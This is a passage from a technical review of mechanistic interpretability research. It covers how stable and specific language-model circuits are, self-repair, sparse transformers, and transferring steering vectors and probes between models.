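Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters if every explanation makes correct predictions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but yield identical predictions. Explanations of a network are not guaranteed to agree in this way. Sorting a list and checking it for duplicates, for example, gave identical answers until a number fell outside the usual range. To extrapolate beyond that range, researchers need to know which explanation will still hold.

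### One copying task, 75 circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits in language models work differently. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using the copying task described above. In four conditions, all the tokens in a prompt were about equally common in Pythia's training data, from rare in one condition to very common in another. A fifth condition mixed the four. With three fresh sets of examples per condition, this gave 75 circuits across the five models.

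The team measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. To test function, they started with the edges common to all five conditions and added further edges from one condition's circuit. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition

If the extra edges were specialized for rare words, for example, this ratio would be well below 1.

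| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy kept by edges common to all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

Changing the condition lowered the overlap only slightly more than repeating the search with new examples did. The extra edges also helped nearly as much on other conditions as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by an average of 0.733 on the others. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look specialized but aren't.

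The edges common to all five conditions performed poorly as a circuit by themselves, especially in the largest model. Edges found in at least three of the five did much better, recovering at least 99 percent of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The two-route example may explain the difference. If some circuits keep only route 1 and the rest keep only route 2, neither route is common to all five, but one must appear in at least three.

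To check that their method doesn't always find interchangeable circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested it on models with two different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and adding one rule's edges didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore tell two mechanisms apart, at least when they differ this much.

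Overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence about whether they use the same mechanism. Two searches of Pythia-1.4B with the same kind of tokens produced circuits with an overlap of 0.39, so a similar overlap between two networks' circuits wouldn't show that the networks work differently. Similarly, two SAEs trained on one network can disagree about its features. However, the stable part of these circuits matches what earlier research would predict. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the core common to every condition.

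#### Why looser tests inflate accuracy

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that ACDC had selected and replaced the information on all the others. Many circuit studies use a looser rule, keeping all of a component's outgoing edges if it has at least one edge in the circuit. Suppose a head can send information to 100 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections. The looser rule keeps the other 99, so information can travel from the head along routes that the supposed circuit lacks.

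For the edges common to all five conditions, the looser rule raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. A badly incomplete circuit could therefore look almost complete under the looser rule. A full circuit already does well under the strict rule, so its accuracy has less room to rise. Tigges and colleagues defined their indirect-object circuits by components, and their results are better evidence that certain heads recur than that particular connections recur.

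The interchangeable circuits come from one model family and mostly from one simple task. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") also found that circuits transferred well between conditions. Neither task shows whether circuits would be interchangeable for behaviour that a model can produce in several quite different ways.

### The same components for different tasks

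Researchers who call something "the addition circuit" imply that it handles most additions and that it matters more for addition than for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They measured both on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

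For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used EAP-IG to find the most important 10 percent of the model's components, which they call the example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task circuit, S, contains every component that appears in at least half of these. Consistency is then

reuse = average over the examples of (number of components in both S and Cᵢ) / (number of components in Cᵢ)

If 27 of the 30 components in an example's circuit are also in the task circuit, its reuse score is 90 percent. The median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6 percent. When the team repeated the analysis with single MLP neurons instead of whole heads and blocks, the median fell to 3.9 percent.

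Li and Subramani measured a circuit's specificity by removing it, recording how much accuracy fell on its task, and subtracting the average fall on that task when they removed other tasks' circuits instead. This specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points for heads and blocks, but 29.4 points for neurons. However, few of the neurons appeared in most examples of a task.

A second discovery method, RelP, gave a similar contrast. Components had 78.4 percent reuse and a specificity gap of 5.4 points, while neurons had 4.5 percent reuse and a gap of 26.8 points.

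Although the gap for components is small, removing the circuit did more damage for most tasks than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition. But a component can be important for a task without being specific to it, because every task may need that component, just as a radio needs its power supply for both music and news. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

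The test might also be too destructive to reveal specificity. If removing any of the circuits ruins the whole model, all tasks suffer equally and the gap is close to zero regardless of what each circuit does. In a gentler test, Li and Subramani compared two tasks' circuits and removed only the components unique to one of them. Removing these components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, as removing its unique components eliminated 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

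The circuits also depended more on the discovery method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. One reason for the difference between methods is that EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which made up more than 90 percent of its circuits in the Gemma models.

In a preliminary test on one Gemma model, Li and Subramani described circuits at an intermediate level, using SAE features as the parts. These circuits were about as specific as those made of neurons but only slightly more consistent. A specification needs parts that each perform one function whenever a task requires it, and so far neither the coarse parts nor the fine ones do this.

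### Several mechanisms behind one task

Low consistency could also mean that a model handles different examples of a task in different ways. Discovery algorithms normally average their scores over all examples and return a single circuit, so they can't reveal this.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two mechanisms in one dataset by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

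| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's excellent scores would have no reason to suspect that it contained two mechanisms, yet 98 percent of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness shows that a circuit includes the necessary parts, but the circuit may still contain more than one mechanism.

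Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They varied each task's wording, complexity or subject matter and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

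Where the two studies overlap, this result agrees with the finding that different circuits share one mechanism. All nine pairs that involved continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, as in the copying experiments on Pythia. Both studies also judged circuits by whether they worked on each other's examples. Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for this test, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

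Some of the transfer failures may come from the discovery method, since repeated searches for a circuit can give different results. The team's margin of error covers chance variation in the test prompts but not this variation between searches. Variation between searches is probably too small to explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but it might explain some of the smaller failures.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method seems to work best when the variants differ a lot.

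#### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use a method called ACC++ to find circuits for single prompts, without averaging. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer to a prompt. For each attention head involved, it splits the information that makes the head attend to a particular token into contributions from earlier components. It removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends strongly to that token. The removed contributions become the circuit's edges, and ACC++ repeats the process further back in the network.

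On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on the order of the names. If John gives Mary a drink, the correct answer, Mary, comes second in a sentence that begins "John and Mary" and first in one that begins "Mary and John". Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share many components, including an important name-mover head in layer 9. But that head received very different information in a typical circuit from each group. When the right answer came second, the head relied on a signal that seems to mark the second item of a pair. When the answer came first, the signals reflected the sentence's parallel structure more generally. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. But the signals themselves differed, so "copies the remaining name" is an incomplete specification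 of this head. It describes the output but omits the input the head needs, which varies with the prompt.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in a multilingual model, where the same components took part in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between them were specific to a language. Two circuits can therefore do the same thing with different edges, as in the copying task, or work differently with the same components, and a list of components isn't enough to tell which is the case.

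### Keeping only the stable parts

One response to unstable boundaries is to keep only the components that a discovery algorithm selects reliably. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mathematical guarantee. The method runs the algorithm 1,000 times, each time after deleting a random part of the example set. In the standard setting for image classifiers, each example has a 60 percent chance of deletion. If the algorithm includes a component in more than 95 percent of the runs, it goes into the certified circuit. The method leaves out components on which the runs disagree.

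The guarantee follows from a simple observation. Changing one example can only affect the runs that keep it, which are about 40 percent of the total. A component selected in more than 95 percent of the runs would still be selected in more than 55 percent, which is a majority. In general, if p is the chance of deletion and t the required share of runs, the guarantee covers

r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

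added, removed or replaced examples. The standard setting gives r = 1. To cover five changes with the same t, researchers would have to delete about 89 percent of the examples in each run, which only works if they have plenty. With larger example sets, the team reached guarantees for up to 59 changes.

Certified circuits were also smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58 percent fewer edges. In an image classifier, certified circuits for single classes averaged 95 percent accuracy, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits and 78 percent for the full network.

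The image results are less impressive than they look because the test for each class uses only pictures of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 percent. This might partly explain why the circuits beat the full network, including on one especially difficult set of pictures, where they scored 94 percent and the full network scored 7 percent.

Anani and colleagues guarantee that a boundary is stable, but not that it is the only valid one. If a network has two equally good routes and the algorithm picks each in half of the runs, the certified circuit will contain neither. The circuits in these experiments kept their accuracy, so they can't have lost much this way. A stable circuit could also combine several mechanisms. If half of a dataset's examples are addition and half are boxes, plenty of both will remain after random deletions, so the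 combined circuit could be stable.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method used to search it for circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

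Averaged over 20 simple tasks, a sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP block produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. Its four main parts have 41 connections to the network in all, including those nine, so a researcher could inspect every connection that crosses the boundary. Of these circuits, this one comes closest to having defined connections like a resistor's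 two leads.

Other circuits were harder to isolate. The six main channels of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team left out some parts with another 1,217. They thought that circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

#### A new kind of network?

Sparse models are easier to understand than dense ones, but researchers can use them to learn how existing dense networks work only if both contain the same mechanisms.

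The bracket circuit provides some evidence that the mechanisms are shared. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the circuit can estimate a lower depth for a long nested list than for a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use a similar average, although the mistake alone doesn't prove that they have the same circuit.

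The team also trained sparse models together with a dense one, using small translators called bridges to convert activations between the sparse and dense models. One sparse model formed a quotation-mark circuit much like the one already described. When the team changed the circuit's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These early results show that the dense model uses the same information at that point, but not that it computes the information in the same way. The training had also deliberately made the two models correspond.

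The later study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role by themselves, but that the same isn't true of dense models. Even if a dense model follows the same steps, it probably spreads them over many weights that also do other work, so a boundary drawn in the sparse model has no exact counterpart in the dense one.

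Sparse models are therefore better as a source of hypotheses about dense networks than as a description of them. They are also unlikely to replace dense networks, since Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability. Still, sparse training is the closest engineering approach to standardization that researchers have tried, because it limits connections during training. But the limit applies to the whole network, and no one specifies what any part must do.

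## Whether a known mechanism keeps its function in new conditions

A circuit with a clear boundary and a known function helps with prediction only if it keeps that function when the network receives a new kind of input, when another part of the network changes, or when the circuit moves to a different network. Manufacturers test how components behave under changes like these and print the results on a datasheet. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on circuits and on directions in activation space.

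### New inputs

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average performance over many examples of a task, but a good average can hide bad failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits for such failures. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit that completes a span of years with a later year come from GPT-2 small. The third circuit comes from a small attention-only transformer and predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next.

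For each circuit, they took 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran all million pairs. The circuit processed the ordinary input, while everything outside it supplied activations from the corrupted one. They then measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's:

D = Σ M(t) × log(M(t) / C(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. D is 0 when the two agree exactly. If the model is certain of the next token, the circuit gives that token a probability of e^(−D), which is about 0.7 percent when D is 5.

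| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Some of this divergence arises because the test is stricter. The original indirect-object dataset paired sentences that differed only in their names. In this test, the circuit might process a sentence about a necklace and a store while the rest of the network supplied activations from a sentence about a drink and a school. But the stricter test is more relevant to engineering, because a component with defined connections shouldn't be affected by activity elsewhere in the network.

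Many of the sentences on which the indirect-object circuit did worst involved a kiss or a necklace, a pattern its description gave no reason to expect. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The dataset contains only eight objects, so other exceptions may have gone undetected.

The later-year circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Its worst inputs were those with a starting year such as 1694, which leaves only a few valid endings. An engineer can work around this limit because such inputs are predictable.

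The team also calculated how many inputs researchers need to test to state a tolerance. If they test 1,049 randomly chosen inputs and take the sixth-largest divergence, there is a 95 percent probability that at least 99 percent of all such inputs have a divergence no larger than that. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way, so it describes the circuit's behaviour within a range of conditions but doesn't show where that range ends.

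To find the limits of a circuit's working range, researchers would have to vary one condition at a time until the circuit fails. Rai and colleagues came close to this when they found that a circuit for the first object in a list worked badly for the eighth. Measuring one circuit at every position in between would give a curve similar to those on a component's datasheet.

Even within a task, the parts a model uses vary from one input to the next. Li and Subramani found that the attention heads and MLP blocks shared by every example's circuit for a task made up an average of 38.5 percent of each circuit. A specification limited to those shared parts would omit most of what the model uses on a typical input.

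Knowing how a circuit works can help researchers find inputs on which the model fails. The indirect-object circuit relies on detecting which name has appeared twice. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), used this fact to construct difficult sentences. If the text mentions Mary again before John gives her the drink, for instance, both names appear twice and repetition no longer distinguishes them. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time in such sentences, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra mention was of John.

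This is close to how an engineer derives a component's limits from its design. The evidence is modest because, as the team acknowledged, someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The team also didn't fully understand how the model processes them.

### Self-repair

A part's measured effect can also depend on the parts around it. Researchers can calculate a part's direct effect, which is how much its output alone raises the score of the predicted token. Ablating the part should lower that score by at least as much, because ablation also removes information that later parts may use.

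McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablation often does less damage. They studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses, which researchers call self-repair, together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

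Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score, and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. The head therefore looks much less important when measured by ablation than by its direct effect, though both measurements are correct.

Self-repair would not hinder prediction if it followed a simple rule, as the effect of a load on a voltage divider does. McGrath and colleagues found some regularity of this kind in layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. This relationship accounted for 92 percent of the variation.

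That regularity did not hold for single attention heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated and the score rose. They concluded that no rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70 percent" could be right.

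#### A side effect of rescaling

Part of the repair involves no backup head or block at all. The final rescaling step divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which gives a smaller factor S′ and so magnifies everything that remains. Where no later head or block can respond, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

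If the original score is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.31. The network has recovered 0.19 of the lost 0.5 only because it divided by a smaller number. By a rough estimate, this rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers.

This part of self-repair can be calculated, but the contribution of individual MLP neurons is harder to predict because different neurons respond on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron was on the list for more than 16 percent of the tokens.

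#### What self-repair does to a specification

An ablation result such as "removing this head reduces performance by 0.2" depends on both the head and everything after it. The same head would appear more important in a network with weaker backups. This could explain some of the differences between models in Xu's comparison, such as the opposite effects of removing the name-movers from Pythia and OLMo.

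McGrath and colleagues suggest that self-repair may itself be universal, since it has appeared in different models and tasks. If so, researchers should expect it in a new network, even though they can't yet calculate how strong it will be. Previous-token and induction heads may be exceptions. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that the network doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of these heads. If that holds, two of the most widely recurring mechanisms would also be easier to characterize.

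### Heads with several roles

An attention head that acts as a backup on one task may have a regular function on other text. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified "backup name-mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which start copying the right name in one family of sentences when researchers ablate the ordinary name-movers. Rushing and Nanda found that these backup heads also copy names on other text with nothing ablated.

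They propose that an earlier part of the model signals that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy it does so and cancels the signal. When that head is missing, the signal persists and a later head responds. As evidence, they fed the residual stream that the name-movers read directly to the backups, which then began copying names. A specification for such a head would have to include the signal that triggers it.

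Some researchers hope to describe such parts once and reuse the description across tasks. In *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to build a vocabulary of "modular circuits", small labeled groups of connected parts that appear in the circuits for several tasks. They divided the overlap between different tasks' circuits into groups and had a more capable language model label each group from the text that activates it.

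They tested the vocabulary on a medical language model with 8 billion parameters. On average, a group appeared in the circuits of 32 to 37 percent of the tasks, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 21 percent for the best alternative method. A reusable part also needs to do the same thing wherever it appears. The team measured this by the largest share of tasks in which a group's label kept the same meaning. Their groups scored between 0.26 and 0.40, at most 0.03 better than random groups on each dataset.

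The team also built a vocabulary for GPT-2 small from four other language tasks and compared it with two circuits earlier researchers worked out by hand. The vocabulary included 23 of the 25 parts of the indirect-object circuit and seven of the eight parts of a circuit that forms acronyms. One head in layer 9 belongs to both circuits. It copies names in the first task and capital letters in the second, so "copies what it attends to" would be a better specification than "name-mover" or "letter-mover".

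A broader description can also be too vague to test. The vocabulary's label for one group in the indirect-object circuit is "extracting and assessing contextual relevance". The group contains two heads that copy names and one that steers them away from the repeated name. An engineer could hardly use that label to predict what the group would do in a new task or recognize when it had failed.

### New combinations of circuits

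Engineers connect familiar parts in arrangements that nobody has tried. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried something similar inside one transformer with about 58 million parameters. They had trained it to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. For the string A B C, the correct outputs of four of these operations are:

- **Copy:** A B C
- **Echo:** A B C C
- **Repeat:** A B C A B C
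- **Reverse:** C B A

They found a circuit for each operation by learning which of the network's activations they could replace with averages without changing its output. To combine two circuits, they kept every activation that belonged to either one and replaced the rest with averages from the first circuit's task. The table shows how often the repeat circuit, the reverse circuit, and their combination gave exactly the right output.

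| Activations kept | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat circuit | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combination could perform echo, which neither circuit could do alone. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of modularity, but it is less encouraging as evidence that a combination's behavior can be predicted from its parts. Someone who knew only what the two circuits do would have had no reason to expect echo. They would have expected the combination to reverse strings, because it contains every part of a circuit that does so 96 percent of the time, but it did so only 10 percent of the time.

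Keeping two sets of activations doesn't connect one part's output to another's input. The experiment didn't test whether the combined circuit could repeat A B C and then reverse the result to give C B A C B A. Some of the trouble with reverse may also be due to the choice of averages, which came from the repeat task. Either way, researchers had no rule for calculating the combined behaviour from the separate behaviours, and they tested only one small network trained on artificial strings.

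The experiment also gives mixed evidence about reuse. The repeat circuit copies strings 90 percent of the time, as expected if repeating uses copying as a step, but it contains only 42 percent of the activations in the copy circuit.

#### How uncertainty accumulates

Even with a good rule for combining parts, predictions become less certain as the number of parts grows. Suppose a prediction depends on ten parts, each with a 0.95 probability of keeping its function in the new conditions. If these probabilities are independent, the probability that all ten do so is

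0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If researchers were 95 percent sure that each of the 25 parts of the indirect-object circuit keeps its function, and the parts were independent, the probability that all of them do would be 0.28. For a circuit with ten independent parts, researchers would need to be about 99.5 percent sure of each part to be 95 percent sure of all ten.

Self-repair can improve these odds. If every function had two heads that could each do the whole job, and each head failed independently 5 percent of the time, the probability that all ten functions survive would be (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰, or about 0.975. Real backups often restore only part of the loss, so the benefit would be smaller. Such redundancy makes a network's overall behaviour easier to predict, although it also makes each part harder to measure.

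Failures are probably not independent either, since one unusual input may disturb several parts at once. That raises the chance that all ten parts work, because failures are concentrated in fewer cases, but it also makes backups less useful, since they may fail along with the parts they replace. Researchers would have to measure how often parts fail together, because an average score for each part doesn't show this.

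### New host networks

Moving a whole circuit into another network is difficult because its weights were trained to work with the components around it. Researchers have had more success moving single directions, such as probes and steering vectors. These directions must first be mapped into the new network's activation space, because residual streams can be rotated relative to each other even in networks that compute the same function, and they have different numbers of dimensions in models of different sizes.

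#### Fitting a map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They picked a layer in the smaller model and found the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated best with it. Then they ran both models on the same web text and trained two maps, "up" from small to large and "down" from large to small. Each multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Training minimized the sum of four squared errors:

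- between up(small) and large
- between down(large) and small
- between down(up(small)) and small
- between up(down(large)) and large

"Small" and "large" stand for the two models' activations on the same token. The last two errors encourage each map to undo the other.

One model can then start processing a text and the other can finish. When the team joined the early layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the combination had a next-token prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium (2.77). A combination of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters had a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

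#### Steering the language of a response

The team tested whether a steering vector keeps its effect after such a move. For each of 20 languages, they calculated the difference between a Gemma model's average activation on text in that language and on English text. They used this difference as the vector to steer responses to 163 English prompts, none of which asked for another language. Without steering, hardly any responses were in the intended language. The table shows how many were with steering, for some of the languages.

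| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The German vectors worked almost equally well in both directions. The larger model's Hungarian and Latvian vectors barely worked in the smaller model, although that model's own vectors did. The Greek vectors worked partly in one direction and almost not at all in the other. Oddly, the smaller model's French vector worked much better in the larger model than the larger model's own. The same was true of Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, so a model's own vector isn't always a good standard for judging one from another model.

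Vectors for languages that are common in web text tended to transfer better. The team had also fitted the maps on web text, which may have contained too little Hungarian to fit them well for that language. If so, the maps have their own operating range, which depends on the text used to fit them. Someone who tested them only on German and Spanish would have badly overestimated that range.

Among the other features, those for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small kept that role in GPT-2 medium, but it also switched attention on there, and the team couldn't explain why.

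#### Reading a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between three models from different families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). They fitted a map for each ordered pair of models on 12,800 pieces of neutral text. The six ordered pairs and two concepts gave 12 comparisons.

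A probe and a steering vector need different translations. Suppose model B's activations are twice as large as model A's. A steering vector that adds 1 to A's activation then corresponds to one that adds 2 to B's. But a probe that multiplies A's activation by 1 has to multiply B's by 0.5 to give the same reading. Sadeghi and Becker therefore translated steering vectors with the map from A to B, and probes with the reverse map.

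The probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The steering vectors kept between 44 and 93 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, although the difference looks consistent.

The difference is less certain for two reasons. The probes scored close to the maximum, which makes their losses look smaller, and on a scale without this ceiling they kept only 65 to 79 percent of their performance. The maps also fitted the texts about the two concepts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

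Within each model, too, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for changing it. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. The comparison held side effects on unrelated text constant, so stronger steering can't explain the gap. A catalogue entry called "truthfulness direction" would need to state whether it was for detection or steering, and researchers would have to test each use separately in a new network.

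### Whether a fitted map is a standard connection

A standard connection exists before the parts that use it. Lamp and socket makers can work separately from the same published dimensions, and any lamp will fit any socket. A map fitted between two networks is more like an adapter made after measuring a particular plug and socket. Researchers need both trained networks, activations from both on the same text, and a separate test for every concept they want to transfer.

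Adapters can still save a lot of computation. For their Pythia models, Chen and colleagues estimated that fitting a pair of maps took about 1 percent as much computation as training a sparse autoencoder. When they moved an autoencoder from the smaller model to the larger one and continued training it, it reached high accuracy with 30 to 50 percent less computation than one trained from scratch. Without that further training, the transferred autoencoder left 52 percent of the variation in the larger model's activations unexplained, compared with 17 percent in its original model.

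A common reference would reduce the number of adapters. Mapping every pair of ten models separately takes 45 pairs of maps, but matching each model to one reference takes only ten maps. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) propose such a reference, a "Concept Atlas" of labelled SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. They run the same passages through the atlas and a new model, record the peak activation of each feature or neuron in each passage, and fit a translation between the two sets of activations. Of the five fitting methods they compared, the one restricted to rotations and reflections worked best.

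Researchers can then search the new model for a concept from the atlas. Searching for chess, for example, led to neurons in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that respond strongly to passages about chess. The same translation can steer a model's output towards a concept without examples labelled for that concept.

The atlas resembles the reference promoter that Kelly and colleagues used to compare measurements between laboratories. It gives researchers a common vocabulary for describing different models but doesn't make the models more alike. It can describe a new model only in terms of features that the SAE found in Gemma 2 2B, so it will express a feature with no counterpart there as a mixture of other concepts. Because Puri and colleagues match only the peak response to each passage, the match shows that a neuron responds to chess, but not what the network does with that information.

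A fixed atlas is therefore closer to a standard than a separate map for each pair of models is, but it fixes only one side of the connection. Researchers have to fit the other side to the new network's activations, which don't exist until someone has trained it. These maps can reduce the work of studying a finished network, but a developer deciding whether to train a new kind of network can't use them to predict what it will contain.

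## Why mechanisms recur, and what could end the recurrence

To predict which mechanisms a new network will learn, a developer has to know why mechanisms have recurred in earlier networks and whether the same causes will apply to the new one. Manufacturers of standardized parts don't face this question because they control production, but nobody controls how induction heads form, so their recurrence must come from something the networks have in common.

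*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks develop similar representations because their data all come from the same world. It suggests that training on many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simple solutions also push networks towards similarity. The networks' shared architecture and training methods may also explain the similarity.

| Proposed cause | Why it would make networks similar | What would remove it |
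|---|---|---|
| Structure in the data | Networks pick up the same regularities | Data with different regularities |
| Many tasks | Fewer internal solutions work for many tasks than for a few | Training for one narrow purpose |
| Capacity | Larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution | Smaller networks, or an objective with a different best solution |
| Bias towards simplicity | Training favours the simplest solution that fits | A training method with another bias, or several equally simple solutions |
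| Shared design | The same parts and updates lead to the same constructions | A new architecture or training algorithm |

Published language models tend to share all of these causes, so comparing them can't show which one makes mechanisms recur. The most informative experiments change one cause and hold the others fixed.

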